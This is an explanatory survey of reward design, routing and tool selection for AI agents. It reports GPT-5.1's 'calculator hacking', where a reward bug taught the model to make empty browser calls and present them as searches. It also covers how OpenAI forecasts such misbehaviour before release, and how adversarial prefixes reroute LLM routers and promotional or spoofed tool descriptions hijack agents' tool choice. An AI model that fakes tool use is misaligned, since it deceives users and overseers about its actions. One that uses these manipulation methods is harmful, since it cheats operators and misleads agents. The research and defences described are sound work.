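Each decision gets three scores. The performance score is the probability that the decision's success rate is higher than that of an imaginary decision that failed every trial. One success in one trial gives 83%, and four in four give 99.6%, so consistent success counts for more than a single lucky run. The cost score compares spending with the average for the alternatives, and the completeness score measures whether the plan is valid and can run. The training program rescales each score, then adds them with weights of 1 for performance and 0.1 for each of the others.

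Rescaling the scores separately preserves information that GRPO can lose. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with two attempts and two yes-or-no goals. If one attempt meets both goals and the other meets neither, the totals are 2 and 0. If the better attempt meets only one, the totals are 1 and 0. Rescaling the totals gives +0.71 and −0.71 in both cases, so meeting the second goal makes no difference. Rescaling each goal separately gives ±1.41 in the first case and ±0.71 in the second. ToolOrchestra adjusts each quantity before adding them but then rescales the total, so it loses this distinction too.

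Suppose attempts A, B and C were three alternatives at one decision in E³-Orch, each tried once and all with valid plans. Their final scores would be 0.77, 0.57 and −1.33. C failed but gets the best cost score, because E³-Orch scores cost regardless of success. C still ranks last because cost has a small weight.

In an experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, adding the three raw scores before rescaling lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.0 points, depending on the kind of task. Removing the cost score lowered performance by 0.7 to 1.7 points and raised the cost, measured in price-weighted tokens, by 24% to 82%. These differences in performance are small enough that luck in training could explain part of them, but the effect on cost is much clearer.

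E³-Orch also learned to favor different models for different tasks. During training, the cheaper model's share of the calls rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems and from 62% to 77% on GAIA. The share fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, where a model carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. When the researchers later added a larger third model, E³-Orch improved on all seven tests, while MasRouter, an earlier system, did worse than it had without the third model.

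### False prices

Both models in that training experiment were Qwen2.5-7B, but one could read 2,048 tokens at a time and the other 4,096. The longer limit may have helped in ALFWorld, where a task can involve a long series of actions. Liu, Luo and colleagues labelled the first model as weaker and cheaper, and hid the real names behind "model_a" and "model_b". The second model's price was twice the first's only because they set it that way in a settings file.

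Hiding model names keeps an orchestrator from favouring a familiar brand, but it also makes it rely more on the remaining information. E³-Orch is instructed to assign each subtask to the cheapest model that is capable enough. If someone swapped the two models' places in the price ranking, the orchestrator couldn't use their names to spot the mistake.

ToolOrchestra's training on varied prices has a similar drawback. It helps the orchestrator adapt when a real price changes, but the orchestrator can also respond to a false price. Neither team tested what happens when a stated price is wrong.

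An accurate price can also mislead. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens on a subtask, while another costs $2 per million and uses 10,000. The first costs 3 cents for the subtask and the second 2 cents, but an orchestrator that goes by the listed price will pick the first. A vendor could therefore win business by lowering its price per token and letting its model write more. ToolOrchestra's reward uses the number of tokens each attempt consumed, so it would count this extra expense during training, but it could not account for a vendor making its model wordier afterwards. An operator can guard against this by regularly replacing each model's listed price with the average amount it has paid for that model on each kind of subtask.

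### Judges that accept wrong answers

ToolOrchestra's reward also depended on a judge. For questions with a short answer, such as a name or a date, GPT-5 compared Orchestrator-8B's answer with the correct one. GPT-5 was also one of the models Orchestrator-8B could call, so it sometimes judged answers it had helped produce.

Language models acting as judges can favour models from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures* (2026), four models rated how well AI agents handled customer complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much weaker for GPT-5. Rating a conversation is far more subjective than checking a date, so any such bias in ToolOrchestra was probably small.

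Even an unbiased judge can distort the choice if it accepts some wrong answers. Suppose it mistakenly accepts C's answer in the original example, before the tool preference was added. All three attempts now count as successes, so only cost separates their rewards, which become 0.44 for A, 0 for B and 0.50 for C. C's wrong answer earns the most because it was the cheapest. An orchestrator trained on many such mistakes would learn to use cheap models whose errors look convincing.

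Su and colleagues avoided much of this risk in their synthetic tasks, where software checked whether the database ended up in the correct state, whether the model had made the required changes, and whether it had given the user the information the task required. A persuasive explanation therefore can't make up for a missing booking. For questions without such a check, a developer can have people grade a sample of the accepted answers, with extra attention to the cheapest attempts, because those gain the most when the judge is wrong.

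## GPT-5.1 and tool calls made for the reward

A model has to decide whether to use a tool before it chooses which one. ToolOrchestra's training could reward needless calls to a preferred tool, though nobody has reported that its orchestrator made them. This problem did occur in GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. During training, the company accidentally rewarded shallow use of the web browser, and the model learned to make calls that only looked like searches.

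### When a call is worth making

A call is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by enough to cover its cost. In the terms of the routing rule, a model should call a tool when

p_tool(x) − p_alone(x) > λ·c

where p_alone(x) is its chance of being right from what it already knows, p_tool(x) is its chance after the call, and c is the cost of the call. If a right answer is worth $0.50 and a web search costs $0.01, the search has to add more than 2 percentage points.

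Overuse means calling a tool when the gain is too small to justify the call. A model that searches the web to find out how many minutes are in three hours is overusing search, because it would almost always be right without it. Underuse means answering without a tool when the gain from a call would have justified making it. For example, an airline's assistant underuses search if it tells a traveller from memory whether tomorrow's flight to Lisbon is on time, since its training data can't contain the answer.

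A search may bring back misleading text, so overuse can make answers worse as well as more expensive. A model can also overuse a tool on some questions and underuse it on others, as GPT-5.5 did with web search in tests by Wu and colleagues, so the number of calls alone doesn't show how well it chooses.

### A bonus for using the browser

Williams, Raymond and Carroll described this behaviour in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025. A training bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and found that it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment.

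Suppose a user asks which of two phone plans is cheaper over two years. The model should look up the current prices. A model that is calculator hacking instead uses the browser to multiply prices from memory, then presents the result as if it had looked the prices up.

An invented example shows why training might favour this over a real search. Training gives 1 point for a right answer and, by mistake, 0.1 for any browser call. Without searching, the model answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time. Searching lowers this to 88% because some pages it finds are misleading.

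| What the model does | Chance of being right | Bonus | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 90% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Searches and uses the results | 88% | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Sends the browser a sum, then answers from memory | 90% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The sum earns the most because it collects the bonus without risking a bad search result. On a question where searching raises the chance of success from 30% to 95%, a real search would earn 1.05 and a sum only 0.40. A bonus of this size therefore encourages empty calls mainly on questions the model can already answer.

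Eurisko's rule H59 also got undeserved credit, but it did so by falsifying the record of which rule had made a discovery. GPT-5.1 really had called the browser, so protecting the record from tampering would not have helped.

### Testing a new model on old conversations

Developers usually test a model with prompts chosen to provoke faults they already know about, which makes an unfamiliar fault easy to miss. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI looks for new faults in ordinary use:

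1. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, after software removes identifying information. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply in place of the old model's.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't already tracking.
4. For each known kind, GPT-5 Thinking grades the replies according to fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast for the new model.
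5. After release, the same graders check real conversations, which shows how good the forecast was.

Simulated conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. A model that recognises a test of its honesty might search properly during the test and go back to doing sums afterwards.

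When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 continue conversations that users had begun with GPT-5, the audit identified calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as a success, but the test was retrospective, so it shows only that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited because it rests on a single, fairly common behaviour.

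Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the test with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 resorted to calculator hacking about as often as it did in real use. The behaviour therefore didn't depend on anything specific to recent ChatGPT conversations, and researchers outside OpenAI could look for such faults with public data.

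### The behaviour in later models

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured across these models. GPT-5.4 later fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, so calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was presumably more frequent than that.

The problem was much smaller in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found calculator hacking in only 11 of every 100,000 of its replies. These figures come from different samples and graders, but they suggest that calculator hacking had become less than 1% of the model's deceptive behaviour.

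OpenAI then added the behaviour to its checks before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The company had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2 and concluded that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. In real use, however, calculator hacking rose about threefold. Williams and colleagues compared later forecasts, which they made without seeing the outcomes, with the measured rates. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies:

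| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The forecast correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but the actual rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error among the 20 tracked behaviours. Chance can't explain this error, since a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in a sample of about 700,000 means roughly 250 cases.

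Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and ChatGPT, which they expect they can fix. They had generated the simulated replies with different software from that used to serve real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, again in a simulation. OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably by then, and its estimates of misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The result is encouraging, but the same kind of test badly underestimated the behaviour in GPT-5.4, so only a count from real use can confirm it.

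OpenAI (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol for a related kind of dishonesty by giving them tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to admit in its final message that the tool was unavailable. This test can catch a model that pretends to have searched, but not one that makes pointless calls to a working browser.

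### Behaviour and intent

The evidence about behaviour is strong, because logs record which calls the model made and its replies show how it presented them. That evidence is enough to apply OpenAI's definition of deception in the GPT-5.2 report, which covers any reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone.

The evidence about intent is much weaker. "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" attributes a purpose to the model, but the faulty reward could have produced the same calls even if the model had no such purpose. If attempts with a calculation received higher rewards than those without, training would have made such calculations more common. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as a passage in the model's reasoning where it plans to pass off a calculation as a search.

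OpenAI's graders read the model's reasoning when they look for misaligned behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll tested how much this helps by hiding the reasoning from the graders but leaving the tool calls and final replies. The average error of their forecasts for misaligned behaviour grew only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where what a model tells the user doesn't match what it thinks. Graders should therefore be able to recognise calculator hacking from the calls alone in many cases, but they would have little basis for judging why the model did it.

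Models' reasoning may also become less useful as evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains substantially less such evidence than earlier models' reasoning, and that Astra is better at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

### What other bonuses for tool use do

Researchers sometimes reward tool calls deliberately, because a model that never tries a tool can't learn to use it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a small bonus with models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge part of the picture. One version earned a reward only for right answers, while another earned an extra 0.1 whenever it answered correctly and had called the tool. The bonus substantially increased calls, both on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, where the tool could help, and on questions it could already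 answer, where the tool could do harm.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without a tool. Using the tool corrects a quarter of its wrong answers but makes a tenth of its right answers wrong.

| | Calls on the 20 hard questions | Calls on the 80 easy questions | Corrected | Spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a bonus | 12 | 8 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 82.2 |
| With a bonus | 18 | 56 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 78.9 |

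In this example, the bonus makes the tool more harmful than useful, even though only right answers earn the bonus. The fix suggested in the experiment is to reward calls that correct a mistake and penalise calls that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two other ways of rewarding tool calls. Rewarding any call, useful or not, led the model to make many calls, a lot of them redundant. When training rewarded calls only in connection with the final answer, the model became cautious and explored too little.

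The same experiments show that a habit of calling tools can outlast the reward for it. The researchers' full method rewarded tool use in the first stage of training and only correct answers in the second. During the second stage, the model still made three to five calls per question, compared with about one for a model that had never received the tool reward. The researchers wanted this habit, but if the tool reward had been a bug, fixing it halfway through training might not have removed the behaviour.

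Redundant calls differ from a faked search because the model doesn't misrepresent them. Cursor's Composer made invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which looked more like deliberate abuse, but it did so to avoid a penalty rather than to collect a bonus.

A reward can also give too much credit to calls that are only partly right. *MATCH* (2026) describes training in which a model earned separate points for choosing the right tool and for filling in the right details. A model that sent the correct city and date to a currency converter instead of a weather service could still earn most of the points. *MATCH* instead gives no credit for the details unless the tool is right. This check would not have stopped calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 called the right tool but sent it the wrong kind of request.

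### Charging for each call

The opposite approach is to make calls expensive. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes OTC-PO, a 2025 method that adds a penalty for tool use to the reward so that a model learns to avoid redundant calls without giving fewer right answers. A simple reward with the same aim is

R = success × (1 − β·m)

where success is 1 or 0, m is the number of calls and β is the price of each one. xRouter's reward has the same form, with dollars in place of calls. If β is 0.05, a right answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.95 with one and 0.75 with five. A wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it took.

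*ToolSciVer* (2026) tests OTC's efficiency term on a model that checks scientific claims against the charts and text of research papers. The model can call a tool that extracts the labels and numbers from a chart. Adding the term reduced the average number of calls per claim from 1.05 to 0.74 and halved the length of the responses. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on one test and 5.1 on another, so the calls it eliminated had apparently helped little. The model's instructions encouraged tool use both with and without the term, so the reduction might be smaller with neutral instructions.

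Setting the tool-call penalty β too high trains the model to give confident answers that it never checked. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time from memory and 92% after one search. With β at 0.05, the average reward for searching is 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874, which is higher than the 0.80 for answering from memory. With β at 0.15, it falls to 0.92 × 0.85 = 0.782, so training favours answering from memory. The share of wrong answers then rises from 8% to 20%. Users may not notice, because an answer from memory can sound just as certain.

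Such a penalty is especially likely to discourage a model from checking its answers. When a search confirms the answer the model already had, the call looks like a waste. In this example, a search improves the outcome only about one time in eight, but the model is penalized for every search.

A developer can keep a model making useful checks by penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 2 and each call subtracts 0.15. Answering from memory, with 80% accuracy, earns an average of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Searching first, with 92% accuracy, earns 0.92 − 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.61, so the model should search even with the larger deduction per call. As with the threshold-based reward for cascades, the penalty also discourages guessing if the model can earn 0 by admitting that it doesn't know.

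A drop in tool calls can therefore mean either that a model has become selective or that it is underusing the tool. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), another system that reasons about images, the average fell during training from about 0.63 calls per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. The paper takes this as a sign of selectivity. Ruling out underuse requires checking accuracy on the questions where the tool makes a difference.

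### Giving the agent a budget

A developer can also set a limit on calls. Suppose an agent is planning a trip and needs five facts:

| Fact | Right from memory | Right after a search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the flight is on time | 30% | 95% | 65 |
| When the hotel opens for check-in | 60% | 95% | 35 |
| Whether the traveller needs a visa | 80% | 97% | 17 |
| The time difference | 98% | 99% | 1 |
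| The local currency | 99% | 99% | 0 |

If each search has to add more than 2 points, the agent should make three. With a limit of two, it would leave the visa rule unchecked even if it chose its searches perfectly, with a one-in-five chance of error. With a limit of five, it may make two unnecessary searches if it treats the limit as a target. ToolOrchestra's limit of 50 turns would stop an agent that got stuck but would have no effect here.

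Any penalty between 1 and 17 points per search would lead to the same three searches. The penalty adapts more easily when the next trip has ten uncertain facts, while the budget guarantees a maximum bill. In either case, the agent should tell the user which facts it didn't check, since a mistake about a visa can ruin the trip.

### Rewarding only the calls that help

*ToolVision* (2026) combines a bonus with an allowance. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers have the model attempt each question several times with optional tools, and count how many attempts succeed with a tool and how many without. The model gets no reward for calling a tool at this stage, so it can answer directly when it doesn't need one.

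Training then adds a bonus only on questions where tools helped in these measurements. To earn it, the model has to answer correctly, use at least one tool and make no call that causes an error. On all questions, the model can make a few calls without penalty, but calls beyond a set threshold reduce the reward.

This would remove most of the incentive for calculator hacking. An empty call would earn no bonus on a question the model can answer from memory, and on a question that needs a search it would usually leave the model with a wrong answer, which earns no bonus either. But the measurements describe the model before training. As it learns more answers, some questions will stop requiring a tool, and empty calls on those would start to earn the bonus, so developers would need to repeat the measurements during training.

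They could also test directly whether the model uses what a tool returns, by replacing a search result with one that contradicts the model's first answer. A model that is really checking its answer should change it, or at least mention the conflict. If it gives the same answer with the same confidence, the call probably had no effect on what it told the user. Deleting the result isn't enough, because a search that confirms a correct answer can be useful without changing it.

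## Outsiders who steer the choice: altered queries and tool descriptions

GPT-5.1's empty browser calls came from a mistake in OpenAI's own training. Outsiders can distort a router's choice without touching the training or the code if that choice depends on text they write. Users write the questions a router uses to choose between models, and tool makers write the descriptions an agent reads before it picks a tool, so both can influence a choice they may gain from.

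### Control plane integrity

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) tested how easily users can steer a router that chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one. They call the software that decides which models run, and on what input, the control plane, a term from computer networking. A system has control plane integrity if nobody can subvert those decisions through the wording of a query.

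Testing whether outsiders can steer a router requires a stated policy, such as sending at most half of all queries to the expensive model. An attack succeeds if it makes the router break that policy, even if every answer is correct. Most other attacks on language models aim to change the answers.

Shafran and colleagues describe two motives. An attacker may want to run up the bill of a company that relies on routing to control its costs, or a user may want the expensive model's answers at a lower price, which the paper calls arbitrage. If an application charges X dollars per query and the expensive model costs Y, the user gains Y − X on each query routed to that model.

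Suppose an application charges users $0.015 per question. It sends 80% of questions to GPT-6 Sol, at $0.007 each, and 20% to GPT-6 Astra, at $0.035 each, so it spends an average of $0.0126 per question and makes a profit of $0.0024. When a user gets all their questions sent to Astra, the application loses $0.02 on each one. If such users send more than about 11% of the questions, the application loses money overall.

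*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds making someone else's answers worse as a third motive. An attacker who can intercept a question on its way to the router could alter it so that the cheap model answers.

### Pushing questions over the threshold

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open routers from the RouteLLM project after setting their thresholds so that about half of ordinary questions would go to the strong model.

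Asking the router to treat a question as complex did not work well, probably because these routers compute a score from the text and don't follow instructions in it. The researchers then used software to search for a short prefix that a router would score as highly complex. The prefixes looked like gibberish, but a single one worked on almost any question, so an attacker would need to find only one. The table shows the percentage of questions that would have gone to the weak model but went to the strong one after the researchers added a prefix.

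| Test set | Router using similar past questions | Router matching questions to models | Small text classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 90 | 78 | 100 | 95 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

No question moved in the other direction, so a user could add the prefix to everything without first guessing which questions needed it.

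The prefix did little harm to the answers. When the router chose between GPT-4 and the weaker Mixtral 8x7B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, depending on the router, and accuracy on MMLU rose from 76–78% to 81–84%. Ratings on MT-Bench hardly changed. In some cases the model's response mentioned the jumble of characters before answering the question. Stray text affects language models much less than it affects these routers, so the user gets nearly the full benefit of the stronger model.

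An attacker who can't examine the target router can design a prefix on a different router and hope that it transfers. Shafran and colleagues tailored prefixes to individual questions and tested them on routers that the prefixes weren't designed for. Between 11% and 100% of the questions that would have gone to the weak model went to the strong one instead, with the lowest rates on MMLU.

Zhang and colleagues also tested prefixes in readable English, which a language model wrote without seeing the router's scores. On GSM8K, the prefixes moved between 41% and 90% of the weak-model questions. These figures probably overstate what a complete outsider could achieve, because the researchers used the same four routers to pick the complex questions that the language model based its prefixes on.

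Getting routers to send questions to the weak model was harder. The best prefixes lowered one router's accuracy on GSM8K from 38% to 15%, but they had almost no effect on the router built from a fine-tuned language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any added text, especially rare words, tends to make a question look more complex, which hinders an attacker who wants it to look simple.

### Commercial routers

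Shafran and colleagues tried 40 of their prefixes on three commercial routers in late 2024, using 72 open-ended questions. They had made all the prefixes for the open routers, without access to the commercial ones. Results varied widely:

| Router | Questions going to the strong model at first | Effect of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79–91% of the remaining questions to the strong model; total cost rose about 1.7 times |
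| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15–21% of the remaining questions up, and 1–3% of the strong model's questions down |
| OpenRouter | 4% | Nine of the 40 prefixes moved every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold |

For NotDiamond, the two effects nearly cancel. It was already sending 82% of questions to the strong model, so moving up a fifth of the remaining 18% adds less than four percentage points to that model's share, and the questions that moved down offset part of that. A router that always picked the expensive model would be immune to this attack, but it would save no money.

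When the researchers paired Mixtral with a different strong model, OpenAI's o1-mini, NotDiamond initially sent only 54% of questions to o1-mini. The prefixes then moved 13–16% of Mixtral's questions to o1-mini and 3–6% of o1-mini's questions to Mixtral, raising o1-mini's share by roughly three to six percentage points. NotDiamond therefore seems to have resisted the prefixes better than Unify for some further reason, which the researchers could not identify because NotDiamond's method is secret.

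### Filters, limits and prices

Gibberish is hard for language models to predict, so a filter can look for questions with unusually high perplexity. With the prefixes used against one router, such a filter caught 97% of the altered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. Shafran and colleagues then designed more natural-looking prefixes. In the example they show, the same filter caught none of the altered questions. These prefixes still rerouted 51% to 100% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the weak model.

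Averaged over ten such prefixes, perplexity separated altered questions from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.7 on GSM8K and little better than 0.5, the level of guessing, on the other two test sets. The readable prefixes that Zhang and colleagues tested always got past their perplexity filter.

A company could have a second language model check or paraphrase each question, but this might cost more than routing saves. If each check cost as much as an answer from Sol, the application in the example would spend $0.0196 on a question that brings in $0.015. Paraphrasing can also make answers worse, because models are sensitive to a question's wording. Zhang and colleagues tried a majority vote among the four routers, but it hardly helped because the same prefixes misled most of them.

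Another defence is to look for accounts that reach the strong model unusually often, whatever the wording of their questions. In the example, if a user's questions were a random sample of all questions, the chance of ten in a row going to Astra would be about one in ten million. But real users don't ask random samples of questions, and a physicist who brings only her hardest problems would look just like an attacker. Attackers can also open new accounts, and an account that asks a single question has no history to examine.

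Capping the share of each account's questions that can go to Astra can still limit the damage. With a 30% cap, even a perfect attack would raise the average cost only to $0.0154, a loss of $0.0004 per question instead of two cents. The physicist would get worse answers, though, unless the company let her buy a higher cap.

The company could also charge according to which model answers. Users would then gain nothing from arbitrage, but an attacker who alters other people's questions could still run up their bills. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends routing by information the application controls, such as the type of task and the customer's plan. Attackers can't influence that information, but a router that ignores the question's text can't tell an easy tax question from a hard one.

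### RerouteGuard and its false alarms

Zhang and colleagues built a detector, RerouteGuard, that screens questions before they reach the router. They trained it to recognise whether two questions belong to the same category, ordinary or altered. It pairs each new question with four ordinary ones and blocks the new question if most of the pairs look mismatched. The check takes about nine milliseconds.

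RerouteGuard detected nearly 100% of the altered questions on four test sets. Those questions used new prefixes, but they came from the same three attack methods as the training examples. The result is therefore strong evidence that RerouteGuard detects known attacks, but weaker evidence that it would detect a new method.

The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the paper reports an average below 2.5% in its introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. In a separate test on 11,421 complex but honest questions, RerouteGuard was 96% accurate, so it would have blocked about 450 of them, hurting the users who most need the strong model.

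When attacks are rare, even the lower false-alarm rate means that most flagged questions are honest. Suppose an application receives 100,000 questions, of which 100 are altered. A detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 2.5% of honest questions will flag about 2,600, and 96% of those will be honest. Sending flagged questions to the cheap model is gentler than blocking them. The attacker still doesn't get the expensive model's answer, and an honest user with an easy question loses nothing.

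Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about RerouteGuard and designed their prefixes to evade it. Attackers who could see only the scores from the router and RerouteGuard never succeeded, but those with full access to the internal workings got between 26% and 32% of their questions through to the strong model. Operators therefore have good reason to keep the detector's parameters secret.

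### How an agent finds a tool

Tool makers can influence a choice that they never see. They publish their tools in registries, which are public directories, and usually write the entries themselves. An agent with access to a large registry picks a tool in two stages, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, set out as follows:

1. Retrieval: software turns the user's request and every tool's entry into embeddings, the lists of numbers that learned routers also use. It keeps the k entries most similar to the request.
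2. Selection: the language model reads the request and the names and descriptions on this shortlist, then picks a tool.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) explains that the retrieval stage is necessary because the entries in a large registry may not all fit into the model's input. The model can choose only from the shortlist that retrieval produces, so it cannot select the best tool at the second stage if retrieval leaves that tool out.

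A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right tool but makes the final choice harder. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, adjusted the length of the list to each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the right tool 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. On requests of medium difficulty, where the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9%. But when makers write their own entries, a tool that gets to the top by clever wording faces fewer rivals on a short list.

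A single description written by a tool's maker can get the tool both shortlisted and chosen. In one set of tests by Shi and colleagues, their tool made the shortlist every time, and GPT-4o then chose it for 96% of requests. Their descriptions contained commands to the model that a careful reader would notice. Later experiments got large effects from wording that looks like ordinary advertising or doesn't look like advertising at all.

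### Winning by wording alone

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking email addresses, with five real tools for each. If the tools are equally good, each should get about 20% of the requests. Without changing the tool itself, the researchers used a language model to revise one tool's name and description over several rounds, keeping the version that agents chose most often. They also tried adding a fixed passage of praise and unsupported endorsements to the original description.

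As a defence, the researchers had the agent's model paraphrase every tool description in neutral language before choosing one. The table shows the percentage of requests that went to the promoted tool.

| Model choosing the tool | Original text | Revised text | Revised, then paraphrased | Fixed praise | Fixed praise, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 48.6 | 68.7 | 30.2 |
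| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 30.1 | 56.1 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.0 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 76.4 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 32.7 | 89.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 27.2 | 38.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 61.3 | 32.7 |

The crude praise beat the careful revision on every model except DeepSeek, but paraphrasing removed much more of the praise's effect than of the revision's. The figures for revised text are slightly too high because each is the best result from up to ten versions of a description, a bias known as the optimizer's curse. With 100 requests per version, luck might add a few points, far less than most of the increases in the table.

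The money at stake can be large when tools charge by the call. Suppose five equally good weather tools each charge one cent and share a million requests a month equally, so each earns $2,000. If one raises its share to 81.6%, it earns $8,160 and the other four earn $460 each. Sneh and colleagues compare this to search engine optimisation, in which websites compete on how well their pages suit the search engine. A maker doesn't need inside information to raise a tool's share, since revised descriptions still won about 60% of requests when the researchers had no access to the users' requests or the competing tools, compared with about 80% when they had both.

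*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description increased its use by GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B up to tenfold. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that praise with no checkable claim could make models' choices worse as well as unfair. When the praise was repeated, one small model's use of a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the task rose from 16% to 51%. The praise never drew models towards a tool that covered the wrong subject, so the factual part of the descriptions still affected their choices.

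Even without any persuasion, an agent's choice can depend on factors unrelated to a tool's quality. In an exploratory test with identical entries, being listed first raised a tool's share of selections by about 72 percentage points, although Claude tended to choose the second entry. Sneh and colleagues found that two tools got very different shares even though they were identical except for a final "1" or "2" in their names.

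### Imitations of genuine tools

An imitation tool can do the expected job and also something harmful, such as copying the user's data. The agent sees only the message the tool returns, so it can't tell the imitation from the genuine tool. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) tested whether a natural-sounding description could draw requests away from the genuine tool to such an imitation. They wrote descriptions but built no harmful tools.

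The agent picked the imitation about 88% of the time when it had ten tools to choose from, and 80% of the time when it had 20. The descriptions also worked on models that weren't used to design them, including GPT-5, which chose the imitation 92% of the time in one set of tests.

These rates need a different baseline from those in *ToolTweak*. In the main tests, only one genuine tool matched each request, so an agent with no preference would pick the imitation half the time. Two cruder methods, which scored 43% to 48% with ten tools, may therefore have had no effect. A test with three suitable genuine tools was more informative. Agents chose the imitation 76% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Publishing three imitations against one genuine tool raised their combined share to 95%, compared with 75% by chance.

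### Defences that read the description

Paraphrasing is the best-tested defence, but it helps less once the tool maker expects it. When Sneh and colleagues revised their descriptions against an agent that paraphrased them, the promoted tool's share with DeepSeek rose from 48.6% to 59.7%. With Llama and Qwen, the share returned to about its level without the defence. The defence also left the tools' names unchanged, and names alone can affect the choice.

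Perplexity filters also fail to catch promotional tool descriptions, but for the opposite reason that they fail on altered questions. The promotional descriptions were on average more natural than the originals, many of which are terse notes by programmers, so a filter strict enough to catch them would penalise good writing. The promotional descriptions were also usually much longer, so a filter that combined length with perplexity might do better, at least until toolmakers started writing shorter descriptions.

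Dai and colleagues ran their descriptions through five detectors of malicious tools, and none caught more than 4.25% of them. One detector that used a language model caught 85% of the descriptions made by Shi and colleagues' method, which contain explicit commands, but none of Dai and colleagues' descriptions. People who ranked six descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious) found Dai and colleagues' descriptions about as suspicious as genuine ones, with average ranks of 4.00 and 4.03.

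Better detectors of this kind may not solve the problem. An imitation can use an accurate description of the genuine tool, so the text contains nothing to detect even though the tool's behavior is deceptive.

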